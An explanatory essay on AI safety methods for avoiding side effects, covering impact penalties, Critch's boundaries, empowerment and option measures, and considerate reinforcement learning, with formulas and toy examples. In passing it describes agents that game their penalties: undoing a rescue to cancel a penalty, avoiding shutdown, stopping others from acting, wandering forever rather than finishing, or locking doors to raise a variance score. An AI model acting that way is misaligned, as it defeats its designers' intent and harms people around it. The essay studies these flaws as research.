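# Preserving Other Agents' Options and Empowerment: Do These Side-Effect Methods Amount to Respect for Boundaries?

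## What are impact measures and boundaries, and why might other agents' options connect them?

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much a machine has changed the world, or changed what anyone can do in it. AI safety researchers proposed using such formulas as penalties, so that a robot sent to fetch a cup would lose points for flooding the kitchen even if nobody had thought to forbid it. A boundary, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term, is the part of a living system that separates its inside from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. Critch and others would like machines not to cross boundaries uninvited.

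A family of methods between impact measures and boundaries scores a machine by how its actions affect the options, power or wellbeing of the agents around it. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person or a machine. The acting agent is the machine being designed, and an agent's options are the outcomes it could bring about from its current situation.

### Rewards, values and side effects

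Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual model of its world is a Markov decision process. For example, a household robot might have to carry a cup from the kitchen to the living room. A state is a complete description of the flat at one moment, including where the robot and the cup are and whether a vase is intact. An action, such as a step to the left, leads to a new state. Chance can affect which state comes next, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The reward is a number the designer assigns to what happens, here 1 when the cup arrives and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later, so the robot earns more by delivering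 the cup sooner.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value function then gives, for each state, the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it starts there and follows its policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The optimal value function gives each state's value under the best possible policy, so it also measures ability. If the optimal value for the goal "cup in the living room" is high, the robot is well placed to get the cup there, whether or not it ever tries. A Q-value is the same quantity for a state and a particular first action.

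The cup reward does not cover the vase, so if the vase stands on the shortest route, a robot that maximises this reward will walk through it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem, in which a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, and the machine may wreck any of them for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls, and things nobody will think of in time. A side effect is a change that the agent causes and that is not part of its stated task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of a room partly reflects what people want from it, and a disturbance tends to move the room away from that.

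Amodei and colleagues also conceded that side effects were a stand-in for what a designer really wants to avoid, which is negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on others. As they put it, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Avoiding externalities directly would mean understanding all the other agents, including people, and making sure the machine's actions did not harm their interests. In 2016 they thought practical systems were a long way from that, and the best-known work of the next few years continued to focus on side effects.

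### Penalising change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a general form. At each step the acting agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state with which the formula compares the actual state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a moderate β, the penalty is enough to make a robot walk round a vase rather than break it, since the detour takes only a few seconds. The robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so it will still break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the same penalty.

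The choice of baseline matters a good deal, partly because it affects how a machine treats other agents. The obvious baseline is the starting state, but a machine that loses points for every departure from that state, including changes it didn't cause, has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt because eating it would be irreversible.

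A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This fixes the interference problem but creates another. Suppose the task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that will destroy it. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an agent with this baseline collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to cancel the penalty. A third, stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue. However, it can miss delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the formula must compare the projected future results of acting and doing nothing to detect the breakage.

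For the measure of deviation, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. The reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by its best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there, close to 1 if y is near, and 0 if y is out of reach for good. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

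$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';\, y) - R(s;\, y),\ 0\big)$$

An earlier approach checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred, because more states become unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one, and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could do on them:

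$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \,\big|$$

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Q_i is the agent's optimal Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward. The penalty is divided by the sum of the do-nothing Q-values so that the units do not matter, then multiplied by λ and subtracted from the task reward to give the agent's final reward. Because the penalty uses absolute values, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Penalizing gains matters when doing nothing leads to shutdown, because avoiding the shutdown then raises every auxiliary value, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

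Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, yet in small grid-shaped test worlds, just five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had specified. Their explanation is that abilities are connected, so an action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to ruin its ability to achieve many, including the one the designer failed to specify. The simplest version failed the off-switch test because it made its comparison only one step ahead, and the shutdown came later.

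In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tried to derive the penalty from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the machine to do something else in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for its ability to complete a possible next task, averaged over all tasks of the form "reach this state". On its own, this bonus brings back the sushi problem, since a task involving food is easier if nobody has eaten it. So they added an imaginary second agent that followed the baseline policy, and counted a future task only to the extent that this reference agent could also have completed it. In deterministic environments, the value of each task becomes the smaller of the two agents' values, and the resulting incentives are the same as those of relative reachability. They also dropped the stepwise baseline, because under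 it an agent that opens the front door to leave the house is penalized at once for the draught that will knock over a vase, and then has no further reason to shut the door.

All of this work used toy worlds of a few dozen squares. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since applied the same form of penalty to agents built on language models, replacing the auxiliary Q-values with the scores of several overseers. This is still not the usual practice. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have considered the side effects of language-model agents much more often when evaluating them than when training them.

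### Whose options?

The terms R, Q and V in relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks bonus, respectively, all describe what the acting agent itself can still do.

Measuring effects on the agent's own prospects is often good enough, because damage such as a smashed vase affects the agent as well as everyone else. One of Turner and colleagues' test worlds contains a pacing human whom the agent removes by bumping into them. The removal is permanent, so it changes the agent's own prospects too. Problems arise when the agent and the person have different abilities.

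Suppose the household robot stands at the kitchen door, which has an electronic lock that only the robot's radio signal can operate. The person is asleep and nothing else in the flat is moving. The robot locks the door. It could reverse this with a single action, so no state of the flat is more than one step further away for the robot. With γ at 0.996, the default of Turner and colleagues, one extra step lowers the reachability of any state by at most 0.004. Relative reachability averages these losses, so its penalty is also at most 0.004. The future-tasks bonus gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability, since chance plays no part here. Attainable utility preservation does no better, because no auxiliary value shifts by more than about 0.4 per cent, whatever the reward function.

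For the person, who wakes up five steps from the kitchen, the same arithmetic gives "being in the kitchen" a value of 0.996⁵, or about 0.98, before the robot locks the door and zero afterwards.

The state "person in the kitchen" stays within the robot's reach because the robot can open the door whenever it likes, so the penalty for making a state unreachable does not apply. But only the robot can now make that outcome available. A larger β would not help much, since it would increase the penalty for every harmless one-step detour by the same factor.

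Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made this criticism of all three methods and used a similar example, a workshop with a single key. An agent that optimizes only its own reward finishes its job and leaves with the key, so the next worker cannot get in. They proposed adding the expected future reward of others to the acting agent's own reward. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency.

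Penalising harm to others can make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of them traps that could damage an absent team's work. A penalty on harm to the absent team cut the share of trap favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the added safety came from helping less.

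Turner had meanwhile come to consider other agents by asking what people mean when they call something a big deal. *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of posts Turner wrote under the name TurnTrout, argues that an event has an impact on someone when it changes their ability to get what they want. The amount of physical change is a poor guide to impact. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would change the world enormously but matter to no one. Impact also differs between agents. If the sea covers a forest, the deer become much less likely to survive, while the fish become more likely to. One post in the series states the conclusion in its title, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019).

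On this account, the locked kitchen is plainly an impact on the person locked out. Yet the method Turner recommended still measured the machine's own abilities. Turner argued that catastrophes come from machines that gain power over their surroundings, so penalizing that gain protects people without anyone having to tell the machine who they are or what they want. This is an advantage over measuring other people's abilities, which requires a model of those people. It helps against catastrophe, but locking someone out of a kitchen takes hardly any power and so incurs hardly any penalty.

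### Boundaries

Critch's examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local network and a national border. Each separates an inside from an outside and lets only some things through. Critch later formally defined boundaries in terms of the flow of information between the two sides.

Most work on making AI systems safe tries to find out what people prefer. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and avoids even the phrase "the humans prefer that this boundary be respected". One practical reason is that different observers can often agree on where a boundary lies by checking how much information passes between one region and another, whereas preferences are subjective and show only indirectly, through behaviour. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*,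 a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary one can respect by leaving its membrane intact, without asking what the bacterium wants. The post claims that an agent with an intact boundary stays safe and keeps control of what is inside, but not that its life outside goes well.

Critch also applied the idea to impact measures. An impact penalty is meant to signal when a machine is doing too much, and Critch thinks "too much" will often mean violating the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. Examples include encroaching on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom, and moving a company's money without permission.

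The two lines of work seem to meet because freedom and autonomy sound a lot like options. If the older impact measures fail because they count the wrong agent's options, counting the right agent's options might both repair the measure and protect people's boundaries. The locked kitchen example suggests this might work, since the person has lost an option and it is natural to say that a boundary has been crossed in their own home.

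In other cases, options and boundaries are harder to connect. Critch describes an electrician who sneaks into a customer's house to unplug a heater, which might even spare the customer some electrical trouble. The customer loses almost no options, since they can plug the heater in again, but the electrician had no right to be there. The discussion under the LessWrong post includes the reverse case, in which someone destroys all of a person's food sources, and with them most of the person's options, without touching the person's body. One reply judged that this is almost surely not a boundary violation, and that a safe system would therefore need the provision of food and water as a separate goal. These cases raise the question of whether a machine that preserves other agents' options has respected their boundaries or has only done something that often accompanies respecting them.

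## How can another agent's options be measured?

A machine can only protect a person's options if it has some way to score them. Economists worked on this problem before computer scientists did, because they wanted to compare how much freedom different people have. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts with three axioms about menus, which are sets of options from which a person may pick one. First, any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose. Second, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus does not change how the two rank against each other. Together, these axioms imply that menus of the same size offer equal freedom, because the third axiom extends the tie between single options to larger menus, and that a larger menu always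 offers more freedom than a smaller one. Menus are therefore ranked by size alone, which Pattanaik and Xu called the "naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

The economist Amartya Sen holds that options differ in worth. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of the field, describes the freedom that matters to him as people's freedom to achieve "beings and doings they value and have reason to value". On that view, four jobs that nobody would want do not make a person freer than two good ones. One alternative to counting options is to score a menu by its best option, but then removing all the others doesn't lower the score. Another is to consider every set of preferences the person might turn out to have, so that a varied menu is worth more the less one knows about those preferences. Foster notes that if all preferences are possible and equally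 likely, this calculation can reduce to counting. Counting therefore suits a machine that has no information about what the person wants, as most of the methods below assume.

Sen also separates the opportunities a person has from the process by which they choose. Foster gives the example of a graduate who becomes a teacher after society has removed engineering, the job she preferred, from her options, or after an official has made the choice for her. Computer scientists' measures deal with opportunities.

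The measures are easiest to compare on a small example. A person in a hallway is about to enter one of four rooms, each through its own door. In the free-choice case, all the doors are open and the person goes where they like. In the locked-doors case, two of the doors are locked. In the random-room case, all the doors are open, but a controller, such as a faulty moving walkway, carries the person to a random room whatever they do. Counting the rooms where the person might end up gives 4 for the free-choice case, 2 for the locked-doors case and 4 for the random-room case, even though the person on the walkway has no control over which room they enter.

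### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory offers a way to tell these two people apart. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If S is the room where the person ends up and p(s) is the probability of room s, the entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely rooms give 2 bits, and two give 1 bit. Entropy falls when the probabilities are uneven. If the person enters one of four rooms 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because an observer could nearly always guess the outcome.

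Now suppose the observer learns which door the person walked towards. Some uncertainty about the final room may remain, and its average amount is the conditional entropy H(S | A), where A is the person's action. The difference is the mutual information between action and outcome:

$$I(A; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

If the person chooses freely and is equally likely to pick each option, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where they will go and has none after seeing their action, so the mutual information is 2 bits. On the walkway, the observer still has 2 bits of uncertainty after seeing the action, because the action doesn't help predict where the person will go, so the mutual information is zero.

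### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used this idea to define how much control an agent has. They took a hint from the board game Othello, where players do better when they have more moves available. Counting moves is not enough in general, since different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. So they treated the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent's next n actions are the message that goes in, and what the agent senses afterwards is the message that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information it can carry however the sender chooses the messages:

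$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

The lower-case s is the current state, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. In the hallway, empowerment is 2 bits with free choice, 1 bit with two doors locked and 0 on the walkway. Partial control gives values in between. If the walkway takes the person to the room they choose half the time and to a random room otherwise, they reach the room they want with probability 0.625, and empowerment is 0.45 bits.

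Klyubin and colleagues counted only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient will not know they have this control if they never perceive the result. Researchers who apply empowerment to assistance often measure effects on the state of the world instead of on what the person perceives. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does this when it makes a person's empowerment part of a machine's reward.

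To compute another agent's empowerment, one has to know every action available to them and what each would lead to, including actions they never take. The result doesn't depend on their wishes, habits or skill, and a person who doesn't know which door leads where still has 2 bits of empowerment.

The formula also fixes all the actions in advance, so it leaves out an agent's ability to adjust to what it sees. If one of two corridors is blocked at random, a person who can see the blockage always gets through, while a fixed plan fails half the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, expected that including this feedback would change little in most scenarios and would require much more computation.

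### Measures based on what people actually do

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a variant called effective empowerment, which drops the maximum. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and the future state when everyone follows their actual policy:

$$E^{H}_{i}(s;\, \pi_A) = I(A^{i}_{0:H-1};\; S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here i is the person, H is the number of steps ahead and π_A is the machine's policy. Unlike relative reachability, this measure can reflect the loss in the locked-kitchen example, because it depends on how much the person's own actions determine the outcome.

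Using the actual policy makes a strong habit look like a lack of control. The person who enters one room 97 per cent of the time has an effective empowerment of only 0.24 bits, even with every door open. Yang and colleagues describe two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that the agent with the key scores higher even if it never chooses to leave. That is true of empowerment proper, but in the formula above an unused key adds nothing unless random actions replace the owner's real ones, as they do in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

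Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, wanted a machine to estimate another agent's options just by watching, without a list of its possible actions or a simulator in which to try them. Their argument for valuing reachable states is that access to more of them helps with most goals. They cite a theorem by Turner and others that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep more states available. They proposed three measures, where π is the other agent's policy:

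$$\begin{aligned}
\text{discrete choice} &= \text{number of states } s' \text{ with } P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid s, \pi) > 0\\
\text{entropic choice} &= H(S_{t+n} \mid s, \pi)\\
\text{immediate choice} &= H(\pi(a \mid s))
\end{aligned}$$

Discrete choice counts the states the agent might reach after n steps. Entropic choice also accounts for how likely each state is. Immediate choice measures the variety of the agent's actions for a single step, in place of the variety of resulting states, and assumes that each action leads to a different state.

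Effective empowerment is entropic choice minus H(S | A), the part of the variety that is due to chance. The two are equal when chance plays no part. On the walkway, H(S | A) is 2 bits, so entropic choice is 2 bits and effective empowerment is 0. Immediate choice also fails there, because if the person keeps trying all four doors equally often, the entropy of their actions is 2 bits even though the actions achieve nothing.

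A machine could raise the entropy of the shared state just by moving about a lot itself, so with two agents, Franzmeyer and colleagues compute the entropy of the outcome given the machine's own actions. If the machine were the controller that picked the rooms, this measure would be zero, because the machine's actions would determine where the person went. But randomness from any source other than the machine's actions still counts as choice.

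They also assume that the other agent prefers better actions but does not always take the best one, so its behaviour varies. The behaviour of a person who knows exactly what they want varies less, so they score lower. A machine that maximised entropic or immediate choice could therefore raise that person's score by making them hesitate.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals, and build a measure from goals directly. A goal g is a set of states, those in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for that goal is

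$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If the process ends before the person attains the goal, the capability is 0. The expectation assumes that the person is trying to attain g, that the machine follows its own policy and that other people pursue a mixture of goals. C is thus the probability of attaining the goal, with a deduction for delay. Goal-attainment power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals, after raising each to a power ζ greater than 1, and takes the logarithm:

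$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Seven axioms lead to this form. If goals that are equally attainable in two situations never affect which situation ranks higher, the score must be a function of a sum over goals. Unattainable goals must add nothing to it. Heitzig and Potham also require that power rises when attainability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so that a choice between two certain outcomes ranks above a choice between two coin tosses. This requirement produces the exponent above 1 when combined with another, that delaying every goal equally leaves the rankings unchanged. The logarithm comes from requiring that the scores of two unrelated situations add up. The formula for C has weaker support because its axioms leave two functions unspecified. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest ones and say that the choice was pragmatic.

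In the hallway with ζ = 2 and no discounting, free choice gives all four rooms a capability of 1. Their squares add up to 4, so the power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With two doors locked, the squares add up to 2 and the power is 1 bit. On the walkway, each room has a capability of 1/4, so the squares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and the power is −2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham made the score for a random room negative because they wanted complete control by chance to score as far below zero as complete control by the person scores above it, and only ζ = 2 gives this symmetry. A person whom the walkway always carries to the same room scores 0. They can plan around the outcome but have no more say in it than the person whose room is random, so part of the difference between 0 and −2 reflects predictability rather than control.

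These figures do not count the hallway as a goal. Heitzig and Potham normally require the goals to cover every state, including the one the person is already in. A goal already attained adds 1 to the sum, so power cannot fall below zero. With the hallway as a fifth goal, the three scores become 2.3, 1.6 and 0.3 bits.

The measure relies on a model of what the person would do if they wanted each goal. A habit therefore does not lower the score, provided the person would go elsewhere if they wanted to. Mistakes do lower it. If the person confuses the doors, for example, they might enter the room they want 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The sum is then 4 × 0.49 = 1.96, and the power is 0.97 bits, about as much as a reliable choice between two rooms, while empowerment would still be 2 bits.

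Heitzig and Potham also worked out how the two measures are related. For a single decision by a fully rational person, with each outcome as a separate goal and ζ = 2, goal-attainment power is at least the maximum of H(S) − 2H(S | A) over all ways of choosing actions. This expression subtracts H(S | A), the uncertainty due to chance, twice, while effective empowerment subtracts it once and entropic choice doesn't subtract it at all. In the three hallway cases, goal-attainment power equals this lower bound.

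The table compares the measures, all in bits except the count. The person is equally likely to pick any open door in every column but the last, where they have the 97 per cent habit.

| Measure | Free choice | Two doors locked | Random room | Free choice, strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice (a count) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropic choice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Immediate choice | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
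| Empowerment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

None of the six measures accounts for Sen's point about worth. A room that is on fire still counts as much as the others. Goal-attainment power comes closest because one could weight the goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over what the person probably wants. Without weights, the score depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. A kitchen with a separate goal for each of ten chairs would contribute ten times as much to the sum as a bedroom with one goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and propose making every state a goal, which shifts the decision to whoever describes the states.

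### How far ahead, and in how much detail

All the other measures also depend on how the states are described. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. In the hallway, recording which hand opened the door would double the number of outcomes and raise empowerment from 2 bits to 3, without giving the person anything they would care about.

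A coarse description can hide a real loss of options. Suppose two of the rooms are upstairs and two downstairs, and the machine's model records only which floor the person is on. A free choice of room then scores 1 bit. If the machine locks one room on each floor, the score is still 1 bit because the person can reach both floors, even though half the rooms are now closed to them. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice of what to record, as a matrix that selects which parts of the state count.

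Salge and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent can push a box. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if it can perceive the box and the same everywhere if it cannot, even though its actions have the same effects in both cases.

The horizon, the number of steps one looks ahead, has an equally large effect. Salge and colleagues use the example of a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Over one step, only the nearest walls matter, and an agent shut in a room can score the same as one in an open field. Over five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells), and central positions score higher than dead ends. Over a hundred steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every position has the same score.

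Too short a horizon is the more worrying error for a machine that affects other people. The locked kitchen in the household-robot example was five steps from the sleeping person, so locking it does not change a score with a three-step horizon. Goal-attainment power has no sharp cut-off, because the discount factor gradually reduces the contribution of more distant goals. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a room five steps away still contributes 0.35 to the sum.

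### Estimating the measures in larger worlds

In a small world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states, so a computer can list them and count. When chance is involved, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then compares each sequence's results with the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences with the most distinctive results, and repeats until the empowerment estimate settles. This becomes impractical over many steps, because five actions make 3,125 sequences over five steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep only the few sequences that add most to empowerment and build longer ones from where they end.

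Empowerment is harder still to measure in continuous worlds, such as those in which a robot arm moves. According to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), the capacity of a continuous channel is unknown except in a few special cases, such as the linear Gaussian channel, where the result is a linear function of the action plus bell-shaped noise. Researchers often approximate the world by such a channel and calculate its capacity by a method called water-filling. This method divides a fixed amount of effort among the independent directions in which actions can push the state, giving more to those where the effect stands out from the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* still uses this approximation. Other methods train a model that gives a lower bound on empowerment.

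The choice measures do not require maximizing over action sequences, but computing entropic choice still requires the probability of every state several steps ahead, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice in their larger environments. Computing goal-attainment power requires summing over all goals and modeling how the person would pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham compute it by working backwards from the final states, and leave methods for large worlds to a follow-up paper.

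Yang and colleagues estimate effective empowerment by simulation, and the estimate is narrower than their definition. From a given state, they try each possible first action for the person while the other agents act at random. All the agents then move at random for two more steps, and the program records only the person's position on the grid. The machine's learned policy therefore affects the estimate only through the states it has already led to. If the machine is about to block whatever the person tries next, effective empowerment as defined falls immediately, but the estimate falls only when the obstruction is in place.

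Du and colleagues needed a method fast enough to train a machine while a person was using it. In a grid world, they simulated 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For continuous worlds, they used the variance of the simulated end states. They describe this as a coarse proxy that assumes the noise is uniform and small compared with the effects of actions. When that assumption fails, both methods can count chance outcomes as options, which is the error mutual information was meant to remove. On the walkway, the simulations end in all four rooms, so the count gives 2 bits, although the person's true empowerment is 0.

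Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the rooms are numbered 1 to 4 along the hallway and the person is equally likely to choose any of them, the variance of the room number is 1.25. If the machine locks the two middle doors, only rooms 1 and 4 are left and the variance rises to 2.25. A machine rewarded for variance would therefore gain by locking them.

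## How does considerate reinforcement learning weigh the wellbeing of others?

Considerate reinforcement learning scores a machine by how its actions affect the value functions of the agents around it. Unlike measures of options, a value function is lower when an agent is in a burning room than when it is in a safe one. The method therefore protects other agents' wellbeing, and their options to the extent that their wellbeing depends on those options. But the designer has to supply some account of what those agents want.

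### Swapping places

The simplest account is that other agents want what the machine wants. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a learning agent on this assumption. It learns ordinary Q-values for its own reward with a neural network. It then constructs a state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, finds the value of the best action there, and uses that as an estimate of the other agent's value. A second network learns a weighted average of the two:

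$$Q_{\text{emp}}(s,a) \leftarrow w\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\,\big] + (1-w)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}}, a')$$

The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. When w is 1, the agent is an ordinary learner, and when w is 0, it pursues only what it estimates to be the other agent's reward.

In one test world, a robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, while a cat wanders at random. When they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. A harmed cat leaves for good, and since the cat is the only danger, the robot benefits from harming it. Robots with lower selfishness harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive. In a second world, a robot and a human share nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1 point and each later one 0.1 less. Rewards were most equal when selfishness was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took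 fewer batteries than the human.

This is a version of the golden rule, and it fails where agents differ. For example, a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat will not. Bussmann and colleagues suggested that counting only negative rewards would approximate the "silver rule" of not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Treating others as they want to be treated would require learning their actual rewards.

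### Rewarding the agent for what it leaves behind

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues dropped the assumption that agents are alike. In their basic set-up, the acting agent carries out its task alone until it reaches a terminal state, where its activity ends. Other agents then use the same place, following habits they already have. The acting agent may not know who will come or what they will want, so the designer gives it a set 𝒱 of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. These can represent several people, several guesses about one person, or the combined interests of a group. The acting agent's reward becomes

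$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

Here r₁ is the reward for its own task and F scores the state it leaves behind. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. With α₂ at zero the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ at zero it ignores its own task reward. In the basic version, F is the expected future return of whoever comes next:

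$$F_{\text{expected}}(s') = \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s')$$

How far this protects options depends on what the designer puts into 𝒱. If the designer is certain that the person in the four-door hallway wants the third room, 𝒱 contains only one value function, and the machine can lock the other three doors without losing anything. If the designer instead treats all four rooms as equally likely goals, each worth 1 point, F is 1 with every door open, 0.5 with two doors locked and 0.25 on the walkway that carries people to a random room. The expected return therefore behaves more like a measure of options when the designer knows less about what the person wants.

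Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it matters whose value functions go into the formula by simulating a shared student kitchen in which every action deducts 1 point. They compared their agent with one that considered its own ability to do the next person's task, as Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks bonus does. When both users had the same abilities, the methods worked equally well. With either method, an agent making salad took one extra step to close the fridge, which kept the remaining food from spoiling. In another scenario, cooking with peanuts contaminated the kitchen and the next user had an allergy. The agent that considered only its own abilities took one step to clean, and the next user could not cook. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect, and the next user lost nothing. A tall agent that considered only itself also put the salt on the top shelf, so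 a shorter user needed an extra step.

In these kitchen tests, the acting agent already had the next user's value function. The tests therefore show the benefit of having the correct value function, but not how a machine would get it.

Adding F only when the agent finishes can give it a reason never to finish. If the next user will need 30 steps, F is −30, and an agent with no penalty for its own steps gets a higher return by wandering forever than by finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with the expected return if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty, and some policy is sure to finish from any state. Under those conditions, never finishing brings an infinite total penalty, while finishing brings a finite one. The incentive can remain in other cases, and the researchers list it as a limitation of the method.

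### Help and harm

The expected return rewards help as well as the avoidance of harm. In a fourth kitchen scenario, the agent turned on an oven it had no use for, which cost it one step and saved the next user two. A designer might want that, or might want a machine that simply leaves people no worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer two other choices of F:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_{\text{worst}}(s') &= \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')\\
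F_{\text{no harm}}(s') &= \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The worst-case version uses only the value function that gives the lowest score. This guards against rare disasters, but a value function with a one-in-a-million probability can then determine everything the agent does. The no-negative-change version compares each value with its level in the starting state s₀ and uses the lower of the two.

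A small grid world shows how the choices differ. Six agents each have their own entrance, and all of them want to play with the same doll. The acting agent plays first and decides where to leave it. If it uses the expected return, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it minimizes the longest distance anyone has to walk. Under the no-negative-change version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for the sixth agent. If it considers only its own future tasks, it leaves the doll at its own entrance, and if it has no extra reward, it takes the doll away.

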